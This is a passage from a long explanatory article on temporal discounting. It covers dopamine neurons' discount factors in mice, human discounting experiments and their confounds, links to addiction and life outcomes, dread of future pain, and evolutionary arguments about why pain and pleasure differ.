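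A second task tested whether each neuron kept its discount factor, γ. Mice watched a virtual corridor move past on a screen and received a reward after 7.35 seconds. The reward's value rises as it gets closer. If it rises by 25% per step, a neuron with a γ of 0.8 shows no prediction error, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. As the reward approaches, a neuron with a higher γ becomes more active and one with a lower γ becomes less active. Among 43 neurons tested in both tasks, those with a higher γ in one task tended to have a higher γ in the other (correlation 0.45).

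A correlation of 0.45 is moderate, and the neurons' rates are not completely fixed. Champalimaud Foundation's *Many Possible Futures* (2025) describes a companion study in Lisbon that also found patient and impatient neurons. When rewards usually came late, the neurons gave more weight to later rewards but kept their relative positions. Harvard MCB's *Understanding Dopamine Neurons on Multiple Timescales* notes that the two research groups worked independently and reached the same main conclusions.

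The discount rates estimated from the virtual corridor depend on a disputed interpretation of gradual changes in dopamine activity. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine rose steadily toward a reward only when the gaps between trials were short. They explain this with a theory in which dopamine helps an animal look back from a reward to find its cause. If they are right, these rates may partly reflect the timing of the trials.

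### A circuit that discounts

Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, looked for the part of the brain that does this calculation. In mice that had not been trained on a task, they used light to activate cells in the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine and has some cells that appear to represent expected reward. Dopamine neurons responded with a burst when the stimulation began and a dip when it ended, as if they were calculating the change in expected reward.

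Steady stimulation revealed the discounting. If the expected reward stays at V, the error is γV − V, which is zero if γ is 1 and negative if γ is lower. Dopamine activity did settle below its normal level, and it fell further when the stimulation was stronger. Campbell and colleagues estimated γ at 0.53 per second, close to the average that Masset and colleagues found, although they note that the Lisbon study estimated about 0.9. They suggest that the balance between excitation and inhibition in the circuit sets the discount factor.

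Discount rates may also differ between brain regions, but the direction of the difference is unclear. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that, in rats, dopamine signals reflected the longest time horizons in the lower part of the striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. In mice, Campbell and colleagues estimated slightly higher discount factors, meaning longer time horizons, in the upper part, but the difference was not statistically significant.

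### From many exponentials to a hyperbola

Each neuron in Masset and colleagues' study was, on the whole, better described by an exponential curve than by a hyperbola. But a mixture of exponential curves can look hyperbolic, for the same reason that uncertainty about a hazard rate does. The average of three neurons with discount factors of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 per second stays close to a hyperbola with k = 1 for at least 20 seconds:

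| Delay in seconds | Average of the three neurons | Hyperbola, k = 1 | One neuron, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.000001 |

The average drops quickly at first because the neurons with a low γ soon contribute almost nothing. After that, nearly all of it comes from the neuron with a γ of 0.9, so it falls by only about 10% per second. At much longer delays, the average drops well below the hyperbola unless some neurons have a γ even closer to 1. The discount factors in this example are more spread out than most of those in the mice, so a simple average of the real neurons would flatten less.

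It is not yet clear whether this mixture determines how patient an animal is. Masset and colleagues found no correlation between the neurons' discount rates and how eagerly the mice licked before the water arrived, but the Lisbon group found that the neurons' combined activity could predict this kind of behaviour. Campbell and colleagues say the link between their circuit and animals' choices still needs testing.

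If the brain combines these signals, an animal could become more patient without any neuron changing its discount rate. Suppose the neuron with a γ of 0.9 gets 60% of the weight and the other two get 20% each. A reward ten seconds away is then worth 0.21 instead of 0.12. An animal might shift the weights this way between tasks, but Masset and colleagues leave open how the brain would do it.

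## How do people weigh future outcomes?

In experiments, people on average want about a third more money if they have to wait a year for it. That figure partly reflects what they pay to borrow and whether they trust the experimenter. Their discounting is also hyperbolic, meaning that the discount rate falls as the delay gets longer. This seems to happen largely because it is hard to work out what a delayed payment is worth. People who discount steeply tend to have worse health and lower incomes, but poor prospects can also make people discount.

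### Choice lists, split budgets and real effort

Researchers most often measure how people weigh future outcomes with a list of choices between money sooner and more money later. For example, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, asked Americans whether they would rather have $500 now or $550 in a year. Those who chose the $500 were asked again with the later amount raised to $600, and then to $750 if they still chose the $500. Someone who refuses $550 but accepts $600 has a discount rate between 10 and 20% a year.

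This calculation assumes that every extra dollar is worth the same. Suppose instead that a person's enjoyment grows with the square root of the money, and that they are indifferent between $400 now and $625 in a year. Their annual discount rate is 56% when calculated from the dollar amounts but only 25% when calculated from enjoyment, because the square roots of 400 and 625 are 20 and 25.

In 2012 the economists James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger introduced a method for measuring discounting that allows for extra money being worth less to a person the more they receive. The person divides a budget between an earlier and a later date, and whatever they leave for the later date earns interest. By varying the dates and the interest rate, researchers can estimate how quickly extra money loses its value to the person, the ordinary discount factor γ, and present bias. Present bias is the extra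 reduction that quasi-hyperbolic discounting applies to every reward that is not immediate. Researchers write it as a factor β, so a reward t steps away has a weight of βγᵗ, and a β of 1 means no present bias.

Experimenters can also measure present bias with work instead of money. People decide how much of a tedious task to do on each of two dates, and a present-biased person leaves more for the later date when the earlier one is today than when both are in the future. In a 2015 study by Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger, people showed little present bias when dividing cash, but the same people showed significant present bias when dividing work.

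### Borrowing costs and trust

People don't have to spend money on the day they receive it. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2019) explains that a choice between earlier and later payments therefore directly measures the rate of return a person requires, and that researchers need further assumptions to infer the rate at which that person discounts future enjoyment.

Suppose someone can save at 5% a year and borrow at 20%. If they can have $100 now or $130 in a year, even a very impatient person should choose the $130, because they can borrow $100 to spend today, repay $120 out of the $130 and keep $10. If the later payment is only $103, even a very patient person should take the $100 and save it, because it will grow to $105. We can infer something about their patience from their choice only when the offered return is between 5% and 20%.

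People who cannot borrow may choose an early payment over a larger, later one because they need the money now. In *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences*, Dean and Sautmann (2020) found that people's choices in an experiment in Mali varied with their savings and with shocks to their finances. They concluded that such experiments may measure credit constraints more than time preferences. If so, a poor household that becomes more willing to wait for payment after a good harvest may not have changed its attitude to the future.

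People may also doubt that the later payment will come, or expect it to be more trouble to collect. Andreoni and Sprenger gave participants a researcher's business card so they could call if the money didn't arrive. They also split the fee for taking part between the two dates, so that everyone had to collect a payment on both. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, think many experiments have handled these problems well enough that they matter little. In some of their analyses, studies that tried to reassure people about payment found slightly more present bias, when they should have found less if distrust were causing it.

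### Average rates and unpublished results

Estimates of people's discount rates vary widely. *Individual Discount Rates* (Matousek, Havranek and Irsova, 2021) reports an average of 80% a year in published experiments, but estimates that it would be 33% without publication bias. Researchers tend to leave out rates of zero or below because they look like mistakes, whereas a rate that is far too high does not look obviously wrong. Suppose the true rate is 30% and five noisy studies find −50%, 0%, 30%, 60% and 110%. Their average is correct, but it rises to 67% if the first two stay unpublished.

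An annual discount rate of 33% corresponds to a γ of 0.75 per year and an effective horizon of about four years. At this rate, a payment loses half its value in about 2.4 years, whereas food does so within a few seconds in most animal experiments. People still discount far more steeply than the 3 to 6% a year that evolutionary models with shared risks suggest.

The correction is uncertain because more than a third of the estimates came without the information needed to calculate their precision directly. Results also varied widely around the average. Matousek and colleagues found higher discount rates in laboratory experiments than in field experiments, and among students than in mixed groups. People were less patient about health than about money, which is easier to move from one date to another. Rates did not differ systematically between real and hypothetical rewards.

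Two other meta-analyses estimated present bias. Imai and colleagues combined 220 estimates from experiments with split budgets. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) covered 86 studies.

| Average β | Money | Other rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues, before correction | 0.98 | 0.88 (effort) |
| Imai and colleagues, after correction | close to 1 | 0.90 to 0.93 (effort) |
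| Cheung and colleagues, after correction | 0.94 | 0.75 |

Cheung and colleagues found no sign of selective reporting for rewards other than money. Among these rewards, present bias was weaker for effort than for rewards such as food. A β of 0.75 means that people value such a reward a quarter less as soon as it is delayed. For money the drop is at most about 6%, so experiments with money probably understate how strongly people want immediate rewards. One of Imai and colleagues' correction methods removed the present bias for effort as well, but two others did not.

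### Sixty-one countries

Ruggeri and colleagues tested whether these patterns also appear outside the rich Western countries where most experiments take place. They surveyed 13,629 people in 61 countries, using hypothetical amounts scaled to local incomes. Besides the basic choices, they tested for five anomalies, patterns of choice that a constant discount rate cannot explain.

| Anomaly | Example | Share of people |
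|---|---|---|
| Gain–loss asymmetry | Takes $500 now over $550 in a year, but would also rather pay $500 now than $550 in a year | 40.1% |
| Present bias | Takes $500 now over $550 in a year, but $550 in two years over $500 in one | Between 13.8 and 40.1% |
| Delay–speedup asymmetry | Won't wait a year for an extra $50, but won't give up $50 to be paid a year sooner | Between 13.8 and 40.1% |
| Magnitude effect | Takes $500 now over $550 in a year, but $5,500 in a year over $5,000 now | 13.8% |
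| Subadditivity | Discounts more over two separate years than over the same two years taken together | 10.7% |

About 54% of people in the survey showed at least one anomaly, and every anomaly appeared in every country. Present bias was clearly less common than the asymmetry between gains and losses, so most people did not show the preference reversal that hyperbolic discounting predicts.

Countries averaged about 10 on a scale from 0 (most patient) to 19, ranging from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. Differences between countries never explained more than 20% of the variation in scores. People in poorer and more unequal countries discounted the future more. However, a person's income relative to their country's median was not significantly related to their overall score, so the results do not support the idea that poor people are impatient by nature.

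People with more financial assets were generally more patient, except for the very richest. Discounting was extreme in countries with extreme inflation. If prices double in a year, $550 a year from now will buy what $275 buys today, so taking $500 now is sensible even for someone who cares equally about both years. People in these countries also showed fewer anomalies in most of the tests, probably because they took the immediate money so consistently.

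The survey recruited mainly through the internet, so its respondents were younger and better educated than their countries' populations. Ruggeri and colleagues also dropped nearly half of the responses, many because the respondent failed an attention check or answered too fast. Their results come from a single survey, so they can't show whether inequality makes people discount more.

### Three explanations of hyperbolic choices

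Some people may feel drawn to whatever they can have immediately. They plan to wait, but when the reward becomes available, they want it too much to wait.

Others may doubt that they will be paid. Suppose someone is sure of money paid today but thinks any promised payment has a 10% chance of never arriving, however long the delay. They should give a payment t steps away a weight of 0.9γᵗ, which is the formula for present bias with β = 0.9. This person would also prefer $100 today to $105 tomorrow, but would prefer $105 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days because those two payments are equally doubtful.

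People may also make mistakes because delayed value is hard to compute. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested this by removing the delay. Participants valued $50 "shrunk" by 4% 12 times and paid immediately, instead of $50 paid in 12 months. The correct answer is about $31. It doesn't depend on patience or trust, and participants can only lose money by answering incorrectly.

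Participants showed the same pattern of choices as they did with real delays. They valued payments too low after a few shrinking steps and too high after many. Suppose someone values $50 at $42 after one step, when it is worth $48, and at $10 after 84 steps, when it is worth $1.62. That person seems to discount by 16% per step over one step but by only 2% per step over 84, which looks hyperbolic. In the experiment, impatience fell 86% as fast with added steps as it did with added delay. Enke and colleagues fitted the quasi-hyperbolic model to these answers and got a β of 0.85, although present bias was impossible.

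People who gave low answers in one task also tended to give low answers in the other, with a correlation of 0.34. In a separate experiment with ordinary delays, Enke and colleagues asked participants how sure they were of their own valuations and repeated some of the choices. People who were certain and consistent came close to discounting exponentially. Enke and colleagues estimate that errors account for at least 90% of the decline in impatience at longer delays. The hyperbolic pattern grew stronger when they made the task harder by writing $40 as "(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12" and limiting people to 25 seconds per answer.

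### Experiments that separate the explanations

No single experiment distinguishes all three explanations, but a combination can.

| Experiment | Pull of the present | Doubt about payment | Difficulty of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the delay with arithmetic | Pattern disappears | Pattern disappears | Pattern remains |
| Make early and late payment equally certain | Pattern remains | Pattern disappears | Pattern remains |
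| Move both payments into the future | Less impatience | Less impatience | No drop in impatience |
| Offer to fix the choice in advance | Accepts, if aware of the pull | Prefers to stay flexible | No clear prediction |

Enke and colleagues ran the first three. To make payments equally certain, they used food-delivery vouchers that appeared in people's accounts within hours but only became valid on the chosen date. The hyperbolic pattern remained. When they delayed both payments by four to six months, measured impatience fell by three to four percentage points. Computing errors do not explain the drop, because it was just as large for people who were sure of their answers, and measured impatience rose slightly in the task without delays. Impatience also fell with the vouchers, where doubt about payment should have mattered little. People therefore do seem to prefer immediate money, but much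 less strongly than the hyperbolic curve suggests.

*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) recommends the last experiment in the table for separating temptation from uncertainty. That experiment misses people who don't foresee their own temptation, and Enke and colleagues cite evidence that confused participants sometimes ask for commitments they don't need.

A field experiment in rural Malawi avoided this problem by letting people revise an earlier decision about how to divide future payments (Giné, Goldberg and colleagues, 2016). People were more likely to shift money toward the present if they had been randomly assigned to make the revision close to the first payment date. Those who had shown present bias in an earlier survey also shifted more. Household shocks explained little of the shift, so for some of these people limited self-control is a better explanation than new needs.

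The experiment without delays may also have a weakness. Ryan Oprea used the same method in a study of risk, replacing a 10% chance of $25 with a certain payment of 10% of $25. According to the research blog Data Colada, a reanalysis found that 75% of participants made mistakes on the comprehension questions. The typical participant who made none valued the certain payments correctly and valued the gambles differently from them. Random answers tend to average near the middle of the scale, which makes small values look too high and large ones too low. Oprea replied that some of the criticism refutes claims he did not make.

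The reanalysis did not cover the study of delays, but random answers could produce a hyperbolic curve there too. They would also explain why people who answered inconsistently looked more hyperbolic. Under either explanation, much of the curve would come from error. It is uncertain whether people make similar errors with their own savings or only with an unfamiliar list of choices on a screen. There is also less evidence for the complexity explanation in choices about food and effort, where present bias appears to be stronger.

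### Addiction, income and early death

Measured discount rates predict some behavior outside the laboratory. Enke and colleagues list links with income, savings, education, exercise and food choice. In a study of 697 low-income high school students in China, Cheung, Tymula and Wang found that time preferences for both money and food predicted alcohol consumption and academic performance. But if hyperbolic choices are largely errors of calculation, discounting tests may predict school results partly because they also measure arithmetic skill.

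The link between steep discounting and addiction is among the best studied. In 2011 James MacKillop and colleagues combined 57 comparisons between people with addictive behaviour and control groups, and found that the addicted groups discounted more steeply by an average of 0.58 standard deviations. This means the average person in the addicted group discounts more steeply than about 72% of the controls. The difference was only 0.15 standard deviations when they included large surveys that measured discounting with a few questions. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Michael Amlung and colleagues found a correlation of 0.14 between discounting and the amount people used and the severity of their problems, which means that discounting accounts for about 2% of the variation.

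Discounting may lead people into addiction, but drugs may also make people discount more. In 1999 Warren Bickel and colleagues found that smokers discounted money more steeply than people who had never smoked, while ex-smokers did not. Quitting may have made the ex-smokers more patient, or the more patient smokers may have found it easier to quit.

In a 2013 study, Patricia Boyle and colleagues measured discounting in 406 older Americans without dementia and followed them for up to five years, during which 62 died. The steepest discounters were about twice as likely to die as the most patient people, after adjusting for age, sex and education. With so few deaths, the size of the difference is uncertain. Failing health may also have caused some of the discounting, since people who feel their health declining have good reason to take money now, even if their medical records show nothing yet.

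A Swedish study is less open to this objection because it began in childhood, when few participants can have been ill enough to expect an early death. In the 1960s, researchers asked about 12,000 thirteen-year-olds whether they would prefer 900 kronor now or 9,000 in five years. Bart Golsteyn and colleagues reported in 2014 that those who leaned toward the immediate money later did worse at school, had poorer health and earned less over their lifetimes. However, the children's families may have differed in ways that affected both their answers and their later lives.

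### The marshmallow test

In the psychologist Walter Mischel's test of delayed gratification, a young child can eat one treat immediately or get two by waiting for the experimenter to return. As in the tests with jays and cuttlefish, the child has to keep waiting. In 1990 Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Philip Peake reported that children who had waited longer at a Stanford University nursery school later scored higher on the SAT, an American college admission test. The correlations were 0.42 for the verbal part and 0.57 for mathematics, but they came from only 35 children.

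Tyler Watts, Greg Duncan and Haonan Quan repeated the analysis in 2018 with a larger and more varied group, focusing on 552 children whose mothers had no college degree. Each extra minute a child waited at age four predicted school achievement about a tenth of a standard deviation higher at age fifteen. This link was half as strong as in the original studies, and it shrank by another two thirds when they adjusted for family background, home environment and early cognitive ability. Among 702 people from the same project surveyed at age 26, waiting time had a correlation of 0.17 with education, but almost none of its links with adult outcomes remained significant after similar adjustments.

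Armin Falk, Fabian Kosse and Pia Pinger objected that the 2018 analysis adjusted for too much. If the ability to wait depends partly on early cognitive skills, removing the effect of those skills also removes part of the effect of patience. The test also stopped after seven minutes, so it could not distinguish moderately patient children from very patient ones. These objections make it harder to say that patience has no effect, but they don't restore the original correlations, which were twice as strong as the 2018 correlations were before any adjustment.

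Children may also eat the marshmallow because they doubt that a second one is coming. In 2013 Celeste Kidd and colleagues gave the test to 28 children after an adult had either kept or broken a promise to bring them better art supplies. The children waited about 12 minutes on average if the adult had kept the promise and 3 minutes if the adult had broken it. Children who grow up among unreliable adults may therefore do badly on the test without having less self-control.

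### Does impatience shorten lives, or do short lives make people impatient?

Discounting can plausibly harm people, because someone who gives little weight to the next decade has less reason to study, save or stop smoking. The best evidence that patience itself matters comes from experiments that try to change it. Sule Alan and Seda Ertac ran a randomised programme in Turkish primary schools that taught children to imagine their future selves when making decisions. The children made more patient choices almost three years later and were less likely to get poor marks for behaviour. The lessons could also have improved behaviour by means other than patience, so the programme does not isolate the effect of discounting.

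There is also support for the reverse, that a higher risk of death leads people to discount more. That risk is a reason to discount more even without any time preference, so people who expect a short life may be right to be impatient. They may then die young because of the risks they expected rather than because of their impatience.

Huntington's disease offers a way to test whether people invest less in a future they do not expect to have. The child of an affected parent has an even chance of inheriting the mutation, which usually shortens life by decades. In 2013 Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey compared people who had started with the same risk and then learned whether they carried the mutation. Carriers completed less education and job training. Because inheritance is random, a lifelong habit of impatience is unlikely to explain the difference. Early symptoms that made study harder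 may explain part of it, but the result fits the idea that people invest less when they expect a shorter life.

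## Do future pains weigh more than future pleasures?

People discount future losses less than future gains of the same size, and many would rather have a pain now than wait for it. Waiting for pain seems to be unpleasant in itself, and this unpleasantness usually outweighs any enjoyment people get from waiting for pleasure. Evolutionary arguments explain fairly well why animals react so readily to possible harm, but it is less clear that selection has made pain stronger than pleasure overall.

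### Losses lose less weight with delay

Economists call the difference in how people discount gains and losses the sign effect. *Are Impulsive Decisions Always Irrational?* reports that in 1981 the economist Richard Thaler estimated discount rates for gains at three to ten times those for losses. An asymmetry between gains and losses was also the most common anomaly in the survey of 61 countries.

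In *Temporal Discounting of Losses*, Hardisty (2011) tested how the effect depends on the amount of money. Each of 199 people considered either receiving or paying a sum, now or in a year. The list of choices let people show a negative discount rate, which many earlier studies had not allowed.

| Sum now | Sum in a year with the same value, on average | People with a discount rate of zero or below |
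|---|---|---|
| Receive $10 | $16.60 | 2% |
| Receive $10,000 | $13,310 | 2% |
| Pay $10 | $9.42 | 78% |
| Pay $10,000 | $10,740 | 23% |

The average person would pay 58 cents extra to settle the $10 bill immediately. They preferred to pay the $10,000 bill later, but discounted it much less than a gain of the same size.

Hardisty suggests that people want to settle things now, and that this wish hardly grows with the amount. Suppose someone would give up $1 to get any bill out of the way, and can earn 7% a year on their savings. They would pay a $10 bill now, because putting it off for a year would earn them only 70 cents, but they would put off a $10,000 bill to earn $700. With gains, the same wish makes people less patient, and it again matters more for small sums. The thoughts people wrote down before choosing gave this explanation some support, but the effects were small.

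The sign effect can also arise in an agent that has no feelings about waiting. *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* shows that an agent trying to get the most reward per unit of time will appear to discount punishments less than rewards, as long as it could be earning reward elsewhere. If it could earn 1 per second elsewhere, it gives up 3 by waiting three seconds. That loss reduces the benefit of a reward of 10 but adds to the harm of a punishment of 10. This may matter for an animal that must wait through the delay in an experiment, but it explains less about a person with a bill due in a year, who can do other things in the meantime.

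### Choosing the pain now

Many people will accept more physical pain to avoid waiting for it. In *Neurobiological Substrates of Dread*, Berns, Chappelow and colleagues (2006) scanned the brains of people waiting for electric shocks. When offered a choice, some preferred a stronger shock to a longer wait.

In *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain*, Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2013) gave 35 people repeated choices between series of moderately painful shocks to the hand. The series differed in the number of shocks and in their timing, with delays of up to about 15 minutes. People received the series they chose. The researchers left out two people who did not find the shocks unpleasant. In a second experiment, 30 people chose between imaginary dental appointments up to eight months away, knowing that the timing would not affect their teeth.

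| Preference | Real shocks (33 people) | Imaginary dental pain (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Sooner pain every time, however many shocks | 8 | Not counted separately |
| Sooner pain | 12 | 15 |
| Sooner pain at short delays, later pain at long ones | 2 | 0 |
| No clear preference about timing | 7 | 12 |
| Later pain | 4 | 3 |

Two thirds of the people in the first experiment and half of those in the second preferred to get pain over with, at least at some delays. In the first experiment, people took the larger number of shocks in about a third of their choices. They chose the sooner pain 67% of the time when the experimenters described the shocks as relief from a higher number, and 74% of the time when the experimenters described them as added pain.

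When people prefer to face an unpleasant event depends on the kind of event. Across five studies in *Feelings of dread and intertemporal choice* (Harris, 2012), most people preferred to postpone losing money or property. When the event was pain, embarrassment or social rejection, many wanted it immediately, while others put it off for as long as they could. People who hurried one of these experiences tended to hurry the others. This tendency was unrelated to how patiently they waited for rewards, so a single discount rate per person can't describe both.

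Rats also choose to get shocks sooner, but perhaps for a different reason. *Discounting of Future Rewards and Punishments in Rats* found no sign that waiting for a shock was unpleasant for them. Their choices fitted the idea that a shock reduces the value of the rewards that follow it, by an amount that depends on the timing. A rat may therefore take a shock early to keep the shock away from its next drink. This explanation seems less promising for the human results, because few people expect a dental appointment to make their rewards less enjoyable for months.

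### When waiting has a value of its own

In *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, Loewenstein (1987) explained these preferences by counting anticipation as part of an event's value. He called pleasant anticipation "savouring" and unpleasant anticipation "dread", and both grow as the event gets closer.

Suppose a brief event worth 1 will happen in T days. After s days of waiting, the person's anticipation is worth α·exp(−δ(T−s)) per day. Here α measures how vividly they can imagine the event, and δ measures how quickly anticipation weakens with distance. The person also discounts everything, including future anticipation, at an ordinary rate r. Adding up the anticipation over the whole wait gives a total value of

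V(T) = exp(−rT) + α·(exp(−rT) − exp(−δT))/(δ − r)

The first term is the discounted event and the second is the discounted anticipation. When T is close to zero, each extra day of delay adds about α to the total and removes about r. A short delay therefore increases the value of a brief event whenever α is greater than r. With r = 0.02, δ = 0.2 and α = 0.1 per day, the values are:

| Days until the event | Event | Anticipation | Total |
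|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 1.16 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 1.22 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 60 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

For someone who discounts at a constant 2% a day but enjoys anticipation, the best time for a pleasant event is in about a week. An observer who saw this person choose a treat in three days over the same treat now, and didn't account for anticipation, would estimate a discount rate of about −5% a day.

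If the event is painful, all the values become negative and a week's wait is the worst. The total returns to its starting size after about 22 days. A person who can put off the dentist for longer than that will, but one who must go within three weeks will ask for the first appointment. Loewenstein thought people commonly behave this way when a reminder card arrives.

The model predicts that people will choose to get brief, easily imagined pains over with sooner, but postpone lasting harms such as the loss of a leg. The longer an event lasts, the more it matters relative to the anticipation of it. This may be why Harris found that people postponed losses of property.

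Loewenstein supported the model with surveys of students. Thirty students said how much they would pay for a kiss from a film star of their choice, and how much to avoid a non-lethal electric shock. On average, they would pay more for a kiss in three days than for one immediately, and much more to avoid a shock in one or ten years than to avoid one now. In another survey, 37 people named the lowest immediate payment they would accept to clean 100 hamster cages. They asked for 30 dollars on average to do it within the next week and 37 dollars to do it a year later. Only two asked for less to do it later. The kiss and the shock were hypothetical, and it is hard to know how seriously anyone considers a shock ten years away.

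In a survey, 84% of students preferred to have dinner at a fancy French restaurant next weekend rather than this weekend. When both options also included a lobster dinner in two weeks, 57% wanted the French dinner this weekend. Discounting alone cannot explain this change, because the lobster dinner was the same in both options. In Loewenstein's model, people can already spend next weekend looking forward to the lobster dinner, so they gain more by having the French dinner this weekend.

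Savouring can also lead people to postpone a treat forever, much as Hutter's immortal agent never collects its prize. Someone who would rather have a treat in a week than today will feel the same way when the week is over, and will put it off again. Loewenstein mentions children who hoard their Halloween sweets until they go stale. He thinks people usually escape this because they stop believing their own plans, and can't savour a treat they no longer expect to have.

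Story and colleagues found that a model in which dread rises as pain approaches fitted their results better than one in which every minute of waiting is equally unpleasant. If dread were constant, the total would grow without limit, and even a minor pain would become unbearable if it were far enough away. In the better-fitting model, dread at each moment is proportional to the discounted value of the coming pain. Someone can therefore discount pain and still want it now, because waiting means repeatedly experiencing a weaker version of it. On average, the prospect of pain grew worse with delay and then levelled off, but individuals differed widely. Only the two participants who switched to later pain showed the rise and fall that Loewenstein's model predicts, though the delays may have been too short for others to show it.

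### Dread and savouring compared

People rarely put pleasures off, as they often would if they savoured them as much as they dread pains. Hardisty found that people reported unpleasant anticipation about twice as often as pleasant anticipation. Waiting for something bad was unpleasant or neutral, while waiting for something good was sometimes pleasant and sometimes frustrating. Dread therefore offsets much of the ordinary wish to postpone a loss, but savouring does little to reduce the wish to have a gain now. *Impatience and Savoring vs. Dread* supports this explanation of the sign effect with three main studies and twelve supplementary ones.

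*Asymmetric anticipatory emotions and economic preferences* (2026) looked for the same asymmetry in British household surveys covering more than three decades. Discover Magazine's *Anticipating Loss Feels 6 Times Stronger Than Anticipating Gain, Shaping Decision-Making* reports a sixfold difference. People with a larger asymmetry avoided risk more and were less patient, possibly because they wanted to spend less time thinking about what could go wrong. Such survey data can show that these traits go together, but not that dread causes risk avoidance or impatience.

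Dread does not always make people act sooner. In the University of Bath's *New research reveals how dread shapes decision making*, the economist Chris Dawson suggests that people may avoid medical screening if the results take a long time. The shocks in the experiments were certain, so people could shorten the dread only by taking them sooner. A person who skips a test may avoid the dread altogether but later suffer from an untreated illness.

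### Why have both pleasure and pain?

An animal could in principle learn from pleasure alone, if some actions gave it more pleasure than others. In 1998 the animal welfare scientists David Fraser and Ian Duncan proposed that pain and pleasure evolved to solve different problems. Unpleasant feelings such as thirst and fear arise when an animal needs to act, because its body has changed or a threat has appeared. They can become intense and last as long as the threat does. Pleasant feelings encourage actions such as play and exploration, which are useful at many times and worth doing when they take little effort or risk. Eating involves both, since a hungry animal wants to end its hunger and a well-fed one may still enjoy the food. Fraser and Duncan said their idea still needed testing, but it would help explain the sign effect, because a need becomes more dangerous if the animal ignores it,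 while many missed opportunities recur.

An essay on the website Reducing Suffering uses an example from the computer scientist Len Schubert to explain why it is hard to replace pain with pleasure. If a robot got pleasure from looking after an injured leg, it would have a reason to injure itself. If it got pleasure from narrowly avoiding injury, it would seek out danger. Marking one harmful thing as painful is also simpler than making everything else more pleasant. The essay also speculates that having separate systems for good and bad events saves energy. A nerve cell cannot fire at a negative rate, so a single system that signalled pain by slowing down would have to fire constantly when nothing was happening, while two systems could stay mostly quiet.

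The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse compares unpleasant feelings to a smoke detector to explain why they so often seem excessive. People accept many false alarms from burnt toast because missing a real fire could kill them. Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass. Running away uses 1 unit of energy, and staying when there is a predator does harm equivalent to losing 1,000 units. The animal should run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 1,000. If the chance is 1 in 500, it should run every time, even though 499 of every 500 escapes will be unnecessary. The same reasoning could apply to pain that starts before any damage. This reasoning explains why alarms go off easily, but not how unpleasant each one has to be.

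### Does selection make pain stronger than pleasure?

A common argument is that the worst pain must be stronger than the best pleasure because an animal can lose more in a moment than it can gain. A single meal or mating adds a little to its reproductive success, but a predator can kill it and prevent it from ever reproducing again.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that an agent that mistakenly gets too little reward for something harmless will avoid it and usually lose little, but an agent that gets too much reward for something useless will seek it out again and again, so even a very rare error can take over its behaviour. The rats that neglected food for brain stimulation had found such an error. Animals that could easily get intense pleasure from useless activities would have left fewer descendants, so selection should have favoured boredom and other limits on pleasure. There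 would have been much less pressure to limit extreme pain. Christiano expects this to make very good experiences harder to create than very bad ones, but not impossible.

The argument depends on the agent having alternatives. Christiano accepts that too little reward for an action does serious harm when that action is the agent's only way to get something it needs. Animals that found their only food painful to eat would starve. Pain strong enough to stop an animal from escaping is also harmful, so there should be some selection against it.

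The researcher Katja Grace doubts that such arguments show that bad feelings outweigh good ones in total. Whether an outcome counts as good or bad depends on what we compare it with. Suppose a snake bites 1% of the animals that pass it, and a bite costs 100. The expected loss is 1. Compared with that expectation, a bitten animal is 99 worse off and an unbitten one is 1 better off. These differences average to zero across all the animals, because the larger one is rarer. Grace notes that this account is weakened by the fact that feelings don't follow expectations very closely. For example, a dental visit can be traumatic even after months of preparation. Her argument also allows that the worst moments may be more intense than the best ones.

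Philosophers have used the evolutionary argument to question the view that reducing suffering matters more than creating happiness. If selection made our pains stronger than our pleasures, our moral intuitions may reflect an accident of biology. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* largely accepts that a single loss could harm our ancestors more than a single success could help them. It questions whether pleasure is anything more than relief from unmet needs. It also argues that even equally intense pleasure and pain need not be equally important, since nobody suffers from lacking happiness they don't need. Evolution may also have biased people in the other direction, by making them value survival above almost anything else. Neither facts about selection nor a person's choices between a shock now and a shock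 later settle this moral disagreement.

### People who cannot feel pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain, and their lives show some of what pain does. In 2006 James Cox and colleagues described six children from three families in northern Pakistan who had mutations in a gene that pain nerves need to send signals. The children could feel touch, warmth and pressure. All had bitten and injured their lips or tongue in early childhood, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had broken bones or bone infections that nobody noticed until the child limped or stopped using a limb. The boy who first drew the researchers' attention earned money by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died around his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a roof.

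Smaller pains matter too. Doctors in the 1950s studied a Canadian woman with the same inability who did not shift her weight when standing or turn over enough in her sleep. This damaged her joints, and she died of infections at 29. Most people make these small adjustments without thinking about them.

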